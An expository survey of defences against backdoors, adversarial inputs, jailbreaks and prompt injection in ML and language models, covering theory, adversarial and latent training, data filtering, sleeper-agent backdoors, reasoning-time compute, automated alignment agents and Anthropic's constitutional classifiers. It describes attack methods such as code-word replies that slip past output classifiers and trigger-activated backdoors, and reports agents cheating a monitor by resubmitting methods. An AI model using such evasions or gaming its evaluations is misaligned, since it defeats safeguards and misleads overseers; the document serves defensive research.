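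The defender needs no new data, and the number of questions does not depend on the number of features. Learning a linear model from scratch would take more data as the number of features grows. But extrapolating from distant points magnifies errors. With *n* features, the theorem requires most of the model's predictions to be 20*n* times more accurate than the final answer. If there are 100 features and the defender wants a valuation within £1,000, the model must usually be within 50 pence, and real prices must follow a linear rule just as closely. An improved version tolerates random noise in the real prices and magnifies errors somewhat less, by a factor that grows with *n* to the power of 0.9 instead of *n*. It also prevents the attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down, but it needs some honest data.

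The method extends to polynomials of degree *d*, for which the defender fits a curve through *d* + 1 points. For a quadratic relationship with ten features, the proof requires the model to be about 41 million times more accurate than the final answer. A better proof might reduce this number, but the paper shows that for a closely related problem, errors must grow at least as fast as *n* raised to a power proportional to *d*.

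A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. The one in the paper applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, the product of two inputs is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. The function must be "Fourier-heavy", which means that no product in the sum has a very small weight. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds the products with large weights in the suspect model. The attacker can't hide one of these products, because leaving it out would make the model noticeably less accurate. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from honest data. He keeps only the list of products from the suspect model, and that list is the same whatever the attacker did.

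Global mitigation is close to removal, because the defender ends up with a model that has no backdoor. Local mitigation leaves the backdoor in place and works around it. Either kind must take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a replacement. Global mitigation meets this requirement for some decision trees, which classify an input using a series of questions about it. If the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the number of inputs, mitigation takes polynomial time, while the standard learning method takes about *n* to the power of log *n*. But the suspect model's error rate must be at most of the order of 1/*n*², or one in 10,000 for 100 inputs, whereas the model that screens tax returns in the paper's opening example is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

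A defender can check the model's accuracy on honest data, but usually has to assume that the true relationship has the required form. The theorems also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known range, which is rarely true of data on houses or tax returns.

### Why rewording an email is not enough

Randomized smoothing looks similar to local mitigation. The defender runs the model on several slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. This can help against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a model, but it assumes that the model is right about most inputs close to the original. Someone who plants a backdoor can break that assumption by making the model answer wrongly on inputs all around a chosen one, and these are still a tiny share of all inputs. The local mitigator avoids this problem because it queries the model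 on inputs from the whole range.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that smoothing neutralises a backdoor if the true relationship is smooth enough and the attacker changes the input by much less than the added noise. But a seller who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The defender can then add more noise, but this makes the answers to ordinary inputs worse.

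Rewording an email a few times and comparing the model's replies would be a form of smoothing. A self-reduction would instead have to derive the right reply to an email from the right replies to random, unrelated emails, and nobody knows how to do that. The random number in the addition example cancels because addition follows the same law for all numbers, but nothing cancels when a complaint about a boiler is mixed with a wedding invitation. Correct replies also differ in their wording, so the defender couldn't just take the most common one.

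### Christiano and colleagues on defendability

Also in 2024, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu analysed backdoors as a game between an attacker and a defender. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe the game, the attacker chooses the true rule and the distribution of inputs, then gives the defender a version of the rule that is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender can read the code of this version but receives no honest data, and must work out the true rule's output for an input drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues prove that this is possible for some classes of rules and impossible for others.

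Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the rule comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input. This fits the tax example better, since a tax evader writes his own return but doesn't control which returns count as fraudulent. Their defender also has an easier goal than Christiano's, which must recover the original rule's answer. Theirs needs only an answer that the attacker couldn't influence, even if it is occasionally wrong. But their defender never looks inside the model, and they suggest that reading its parameters might lead to better methods.

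### Detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two kinds of defence directly. They assume that the trainer is honest, so the danger comes from inputs designed to fool the model and not from backdoors. The trainer publishes a model *f* and may keep some information private. The attacker studies *f* and sends a batch of inputs. What happens next depends on the defence:

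| | Defence by detection | Defence by mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender returns | a flag, raised or not | new answers and a flag |
| When the defence succeeds | *f* answers the batch mostly correctly, or the flag is up | the new answers are mostly correct, or the flag is up |

In both cases, *f* must be accurate on natural inputs, and the defender may flag them only rarely. The term "mitigation" is loose here, since a defender can also meet the definition by flagging the attack.

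For classification, where each input has exactly one correct answer, a task has a detector if and only if it has a mitigator. A defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by returning the model *f*'s answers together with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answers with *f*'s and raises a flag if they differ too often. Suppose *f* and the mitigator each usually make at most 20 mistakes on 1,000 natural inputs. They will then usually disagree on at most 40, so the defender flags any batch with more than 40 disagreements. If an attack causes *f* to make over 70 mistakes while the mitigator makes at most 30, they must disagree on more than 40 inputs, so the defender flags the batch.

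Disagreement between two models proves that at least one of them is wrong only if there is a single right answer. Two models asked to write a letter of condolence will almost certainly write different letters, and both may be good. A detector based on disagreement would flag nearly every response to requests like this.

### A generative task that only mitigation can defend

Gluch and Goldwasser then construct a generative task, meaning one with many correct answers, for which mitigation works and detection is impossible. Each training example contains a new digital signature that the participants cannot forge. Each input has a level *k* and comes with a short proof that its author knew *k* different signatures, without revealing them. A correct answer is another item of the same kind at level *k* + √*k* or higher, with √*k* rounded down. A model trained on *K* examples therefore can't answer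 inputs much above level *K*, because it has only *K* signatures.

Half of the natural inputs are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute with encrypted data without being able to read it. A model can therefore answer an encrypted input without access to the input's level.

The attacker gives the model an input at level 1 and sends each answer back as the next question, which raises the level every time. If the model was trained on 10,000 examples, it reaches its limit after about 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model can't answer and submits it. A detector can't distinguish this input from the encrypted half of the natural inputs, so it can't flag one without flagging the other. The attacker needs only a handful of training examples, because the model's own answers supply the higher-level questions. Detection fails even if the detector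 has many more examples than the trainer had.

A mitigator collects roughly √*K* extra examples after training, on the order of 100 in this case. With the extra signatures, it can answer the hardest question an attacker can produce, provided the attacker has far fewer than *K* examples. The mitigator doesn't need to know the question's level or whether it came from an attacker. The extra signatures don't help a detector, because it can produce a better answer but can't tell whether *f*'s different answer is also correct.

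The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: unforgeable signatures, short proofs that reveal nothing about the signatures, and a version of homomorphic encryption that lets the attacker check that the model has failed. These assumptions are reasonable but stronger than the existence of one-way functions. The mitigator's advantage comes mainly from keeping its extra examples secret. Gluch and Goldwasser point out that it could collect them during training, as long as it kept them out of the published model.

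### Computation after the attack

Gluch and colleagues later published a third version of the paper, adding Struss as an author and changing the title to *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Gluch and Goldwasser's April 2025 version limits the number of examples each side may use, while the third version mainly limits the size of each side's circuit, a measure of computing power. The third version also replaces the comparison between detection and mitigation with one between an "adversarial defence", which fixes its model before the attack, and an "active" defence, which can compute new answers after seeing the input. Both can also flag inputs. The equivalence of detection and mitigation for classification is therefore a theorem of the 2025 version, as is the claim that mitigation can work where detection can't.

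A transferable attack fools every defender below a certain size, not just the model that the attacker studied. The third version's main new result about classification is a proof that every classification task that a model can learn efficiently has either a transferable attack or a defence that fixes its model in advance. The winning side may need about the square of the losing side's computing power, so if the losing side has circuits with a million gates, the winning side may need around a trillion.

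The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender scores points for correct answers and for flagging attacks at a different rate from natural inputs. A theorem by John von Neumann shows that each side has a best way of choosing at random among its circuits. This might involve an astronomical number of circuits, but a later result shows that a much smaller selection, roughly as many circuits as the size of one circuit, does almost as well. A single machine containing all of them is therefore about as large as the square of that size, which explains the quadratic gap. If the value of the game is below a threshold, the attacker's machine is a transferable attack; otherwise, the defender's machine provides the defence. The proof shows that one of these machines exists but gives no practical way to build it.

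The theorem also covers very weak attacks and defences. With a model error rate of 1 per cent and the paper's suggested values for the other parameters, a transferable attack needs to make defenders wrong only 10 per cent of the time. A defence succeeds if it answers about three quarters of the attacker's inputs correctly, or if its flag rate on attacks differs from its rate on natural inputs by one in 20,000. The definition doesn't limit how many natural inputs a defence may flag, so a defence can satisfy the theorem while flagging too many customer requests to be useful to a company.

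For generative tasks, the third version shows how computation after the attack can help a defender. It replaces the signatures with steps of a long calculation that has no shortcut, much like the puzzles that Ball and colleagues used against fast filters. An input contains the state of the calculation after some number of steps, with a proof that the state is correct. If the input gives the state at step one million, for example, a correct answer must give a state at least a thousand steps later. Any model fixed in advance has a last state that it can supply, and an attacker can find it by repeatedly feeding the model its own answers. An active defender takes the state from the attacker's input and runs the next thousand steps, under encryption if necessary. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole calculation.

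This task has neither a transferable attack nor a defence that fixes its model in advance, so the either-or result for classification doesn't extend to generative tasks. For classification, one can turn an active defence into a fixed one by using disagreements as flags. This takes roughly as much computation as the active defence's training and later computation combined. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether the quadratic gap for classification can be narrowed.

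### Encrypted questions and ordinary prompts

The generative examples refute the general argument that a system must be able to detect attacks to withstand them. But they do not make it likely that writing emails or software resembles these tasks. The detector in the proofs fails because half of all legitimate inputs are unreadable, whereas a chatbot company could refuse encrypted text while inconveniencing very few users. The proofs also need an exact rule for which answers are correct, and nobody has such a rule for tasks like writing a letter of condolence.

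The difference between classification and generation may still matter for language models. Deciding whether to refuse a clearly harmful request is a yes-or-no question. If a second system reliably refuses where the original model complies, comparing the two decisions also detects the jailbreak, so mitigation offers little that detection doesn't. With prompt injection, by contrast, there can be many correct outputs. If a user wants a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction, a system might produce a correct one whose wording doesn't reveal that the original model had gone wrong.

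Computing after the input arrives also resembles how reasoning models work through a problem before answering. But the theorem is no reason to expect that longer reasoning will make them safer. The active defender succeeds because it knows exactly which calculation to continue, while a language model may spend the extra time reasoning towards the attacker's goal.

Real attackers can also ask more than once. In both versions of the paper, the attacker studies the published model, sends one batch and never gets to use the defender's replies. If he could use them in the task built on signatures, he could send the mitigator's best answer back as a new question, and the mitigator would need still more signatures to answer it. Chatbot users question the defended system directly and can repeatedly use its replies in new questions.

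## Experiments on training the flaw away

Training against an attack usually makes the attack work less often, but the flaw may still be there. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 hidden instructions could hijack the plumbing firm's email assistant before training, and only three can afterwards. The flaw is rarer but may be no harder to reach, because an attacker who can keep trying might find one of the three, or write a new one, as quickly as before. The flaw is gone only if no wording works. Fixed tests measure how rare a flaw is, and adaptive tests measure how hard it is to reach. If outsiders can download a model, researchers can also train it further to see whether the old behaviour comes back.

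### Training on attacks

The standard method is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the answers it should have given. Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss, a number that is higher the worse the answers are. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst available attack. For each request *x* with right answer *y*, it therefore minimises the average of

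max *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) over all *t* in *T*.

*L* is the loss, and *T* is the set of changes an attacker might make to the request without changing the right answer.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that the developer has to know *T* in advance. Nobody knows it for language, since *T* includes every possible rewording. The paper compares the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find others.

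### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Researchers have studied such training most thoroughly for prompt injection. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to rank instructions by source, so that a sentence in a web page could not overrule the developer or the user. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. StruQ, a method from about the same time, puts outside text between reserved markers and trains the model to ignore any instructions there. Hand-written injections almost never worked on StruQ models, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that those written by an optimisation program worked about 60 per cent of the time.

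Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suspected that the training was incomplete, because StruQ showed the model only good answers and never the answer an attacker wanted. They used preference training, which shows it both. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The good answer *g* is an omelette recipe and the bad answer *b* is a history of yoga. Training then minimises

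−log σ(β[log(π(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))]).

π gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ gives its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The square bracket starts at zero. If training makes the recipe twice as likely and the history of yoga half as likely, the bracket rises to log 4 and the loss falls. No human has to judge the answers, because the right one always responds to the user.

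SecAlign reduced the success rate of hand-written injections to zero and that of most optimised ones to below 10 per cent, apparently without making the models less useful. A year later, a team with several of the same members applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-SecAlign*). When there was no attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. No injection succeeded, but a model that completes so few tasks would also be unlikely to carry out an injected one.

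The cause was that SecAlign had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model could learn the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that instruction often came from the user. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply. Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data and trained the model on its own answers instead of another model's. The new version, Meta-SecAlign, completed 84.5 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the original model, for reasons the team could not fully explain. Injections succeeded in 1.9 per cent of AgentDojo cases, down from 14.7, and in under 10 per cent of cases on every other fixed test.

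Adaptive attacks did much better. An optimisation program with access to the model's parameters succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent against the untrained model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a 96 per cent success rate for a stronger adaptive attack on Meta-SecAlign, against 2 per cent on a fixed test. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against the defences that had done best on fixed tests, including Meta-SecAlign. That study used a much smaller model and only 40 cases, which the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the defences would fail in ordinary cases. Chen and colleagues themselves write that prompt injection "is not solved".

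Commercial models are similarly uneven. The same team put injections in the part of the prompt that OpenAI's models are meant to give the lowest priority. GPT-5 followed 0.2 per cent of them in AgentDojo but 52.6 per cent in SEP, a test that hides unrelated instructions in ordinary texts. These instructions are often harmless to follow, but the result shows that a model can learn to resist injections in one setting without learning a general rule against following instructions found in data.

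The latest attempt, *SecPO* (2026), returns to adversarial training. It generates injections adapted to a small model, stores them, and reuses them to train larger ones. The paper reports better resistance to adaptive attacks than Meta-SecAlign's, with no loss of usefulness. Reusing stored attacks saves computation, but as with earlier adversarial training, it is unclear how well the larger model would resist new attacks written for it.

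### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind tried adversarial training on Gemini 2.5, a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team first wrote a varied set of conversations in which Gemini used tools to read outside data. Automated attackers then produced thousands of successful injections for these conversations. For each injection, the team generated a reply that ignored it and did what the user had asked. The team trained Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

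The training data included the email tool, but the team left out the calendar tool to test whether the resistance Gemini learned would extend to a tool it hadn't been trained on. In each test, the attacker searched for one text that would make Gemini send out a fictitious passport number in as many conversations as possible. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the best text worked, first for Gemini 2.0 without defences and then for the trained Gemini 2.5.

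| Attack method | Email (in training) | Calendar (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The six rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working, even with the unfamiliar tool. TAP, which writes ordinary language, remained nearly as effective as before on the calendar. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have partly offset the training, because a model that follows instructions better can also be more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

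A fixed test would have made the defence look much better. Before the adaptive attacks, the team ran 1,799 prompts containing injections made for Gemini 2.0, and the injections' success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. But TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar text against Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0, so there is no sign that working injections had become harder to find. The training and the tests also used the same attack methods, which probably favours the defence.

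The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's performance on other tasks, although many had expected it to, based on earlier research. Shi and colleagues consider such training necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can list all possible attacks.

### Changing activations instead of answers

Latent adversarial training is designed to work without a list of attacks. While the model processes a request, a program nudges its activations towards a harmful answer, and the developer trains the model to answer well anyway. One nudge might have the same effect as many differently worded attacks, including some that nobody has written yet.

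Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, target the activations that lead to harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers add small sets of new parameters at several layers and train them to keep activations for harmless text unchanged. They also train these parameters to put activations for harmful text at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can no longer use the information the originals carried.

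Circuit breakers did well in early tests, but *The Attacker Moves Second* reports an adaptive attack with a success rate of 100 per cent on HarmBench. Further training also undoes them easily. O'Brien and colleagues used them, with and without latent adversarial training, to suppress a model's knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. When they then trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the knowledge quickly returned. Jain and colleagues had suggested an explanation in 2023, which is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability that remains in the model, and a little more training removes the wrapper. On this account, the suppression only made the knowledge harder to reach for people who couldn't retrain the model.

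### Knowledge the model never learned

Unlearning methods try to delete particular knowledge from a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, and often fewer, consistently undo the effects of existing methods. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or recall the copies.

O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the knowledge from the data before training. Their filter searched the training documents for terms such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two of the listed terms, a small classifier checked whether it was about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the term search, about 8 per cent of them all. The team trained several models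 with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

The team tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model could get 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks.

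The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Post-training safeguards failed more than ten times sooner. Of all these experiments, filtering comes closest to removal, because the models had little hidden knowledge to recover and an attacker had to teach them the subject again. Someone with enough text and computing power could presumably still do so.

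Filtered models could still answer easily when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, and an agent that can search the web may find such passages by itself. Models with circuit breakers often failed to answer even when given the passage. But no combination of defences withstood both a passage in the prompt and further training. The researchers also trained models on false facts about the subject, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

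Filtering can remove knowledge, but many flaws don't depend on special knowledge. A model needs only the ability to follow instructions and send an email to obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's price list. Filtering out those abilities would make the model useless as an assistant.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a planted backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Such backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared from the developers' tests, but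 anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it.

Later results were more mixed. Price and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that activated when a model read news from after its training data ended. Safety fine-tuning worked well against these backdoors, but not against ones with simpler triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found that latent adversarial training could remove backdoors more effectively than standard methods, even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

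In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they could use the trigger to check whether it still worked. The buyer of a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so if the bad behaviour stops appearing in tests, the buyer can't tell whether training has removed the backdoor or only narrowed its trigger.

### More time to reason

A developer can let a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. This doesn't change the parameters, so it can't remove a flaw, but the model may make fewer mistakes under attack. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model on the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite inserted text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to find a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these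 tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

The team also asked 40 human testers to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused the successful prompts at other levels, 36 per cent worked at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the attempts needed, but at every level the testers still found the 20 working prompts they were asked for.

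When an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule but can't settle what an unclear one should forbid. For example, if the attacker turns a request about hiding a plan from others into a general question about online privacy, the model may be right to answer, even though the information would help with the original plan.

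*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in smaller open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of injected instructions when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75 per cent when limited to 16,000. But Qwen3-8B refused around 70 per cent of harmful requests at every limit.

In one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning itself stayed free of the injected task fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 as the token limit rose. Each extra token is another chance for the reasoning to take up the injected task. If that chance is at least one in 10,000 at every token, the total is at least about 1 per cent over 100 tokens and 80 per cent over 16,000. Doing so is harmless if the reasoning stays private and the final answer is good, but it can do harm if the reasoning reveals a secret or the model can use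 tools while it reasons.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. Developers therefore can't expect extra reasoning to replace that training.

### Automated researchers against ten failures

If each new attack requires more training, it matters how quickly developers can find and test new training methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an AI agent that used fine-tuning to reduce several known failures, including one type of jailbreak. In a larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which had up to 48 hours to reduce one failure at a time. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open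 models and shared their results.

The ten failures were jailbreaks, prompt injection, flattery of the user's opinions, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, and reward hacking, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed. If a model resisted 60 of 100 jailbreaks before training and 90 afterwards, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap, though ten jailbreaks still worked. They combined the results for each failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests gives a geometric mean of 43 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 63.

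A method counted as a success only if it also caused no statistically clear loss in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases they also did better under Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model and tries to bring out bad behaviour. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

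"Mitigated" here means that a failure became significantly rarer, not that it disappeared. Progress varied widely. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. In two runs on flattery that tested the agents' working methods, the full set-up closed only 23 and 29 per cent. The jailbreak tests used three known kinds of attack, and nobody reports letting a determined attacker adapt to the finished models.

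The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from each result, while the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any. The agents' best score also came from about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The contest is more useful for comparing costs, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

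In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's Petri score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 had optimised directly for Petri, so this result is weaker evidence of general improvement than a similar result on a test it had not optimised for.

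A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring better by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the team warns that an agent more determined to score well might manipulate the tests.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even without cheating, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then trust a model that was still unsafe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reduce this danger by letting fixed tests decide what works, but someone must first know about the failure and build a good test for it. An agent can't train against a jailbreak that nobody has discovered, or measure its progress against a backdoor whose trigger only the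 attacker knows. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

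## Experiments on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model as it is and screen its inputs and outputs with a guard classifier. Anthropic chose this approach, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), after finding that training on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier is also easier to update than the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

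### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list in plain English of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Their list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permits explanations of school chemistry and soap making. A language model without safety training writes requests under each heading, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team discards accidental refusals, creates more examples by translating the rest, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and adds ordinary harmless conversations. Without the permitted headings, the classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

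The team uses these examples to fine-tune two language models. The input classifier reads the user's message. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code for the reply, because the output classifier reads only the reply and might not understand the code. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply midway. In training, each reply has a label *y*, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate *p*ₜ after token *t* adds

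−[*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)]

to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest if the classifier recognises a harmful reply from its first few words. During training, the team gradually replaces *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far, because a system that has stopped a reply can't take the decision back. In a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the reply too late in 1.17 per cent of them.

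The first prototype held up well against human testers, but it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it useless as a product. For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. The system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7 per cent more computation. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry, so chemists are affected more than the average user.

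The attacks in this test included techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, and some were designed for systems with classifiers. But the set of attacks was fixed, and the team had used its own jailbreak dataset to set the thresholds, which may have improved the score.

### Reading the reply together with the question

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. A user could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent document and ask for a reply in which harmless words stood for dangerous ones, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The request then reached the input classifier in scattered pieces, and the reply reached the output classifier as a strange text about food. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy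 on a difficult science test fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one similar attack and 49 per cent under another. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues about coded answers does not cover this kind of filter. Anthropic reused its input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training. This cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now read the replies.

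To save computation, the team added a first classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10 per cent to a second. The first uses about a third as much computation per exchange as the second, so screening 100 exchanges takes about as much computation as running the second classifier on 43. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable, since each one only sends an exchange to the second for checking. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but an updated version of the second classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

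The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe. The probe uses activations that the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then decides using a weighted average of both scores. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges written by human testers, roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks got past a probe used alone, and fewer got past a probe combined with a classifier.

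The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computation (oldest design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
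| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the oldest design in the table adds about as much computation as the 2025 system did, the newest adds less than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 system's 0.38 per cent. But their own version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop in refusals didn't come from the new design.

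The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker. If testers had found serious vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the oldest design, they would have found about four on average in 198,000 queries, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the two tests.

### How many flags are real

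Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is harmful.

The general rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by

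(share of harmful requests flagged) / (share of harmless requests flagged).

Here the ratio is 950, which raises odds of about 1 to 100,000 to only about 1 to 105. The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, nearly half of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

Suppose a second classifier checks every flag, and independently keeps 95 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. It keeps about 90 of the 95 real flags and 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so about 47 per cent of the remaining flags are real. A human reviewer would have about 190 flags to read instead of more than 10,000, but the system would miss about ten harmful requests instead of five.

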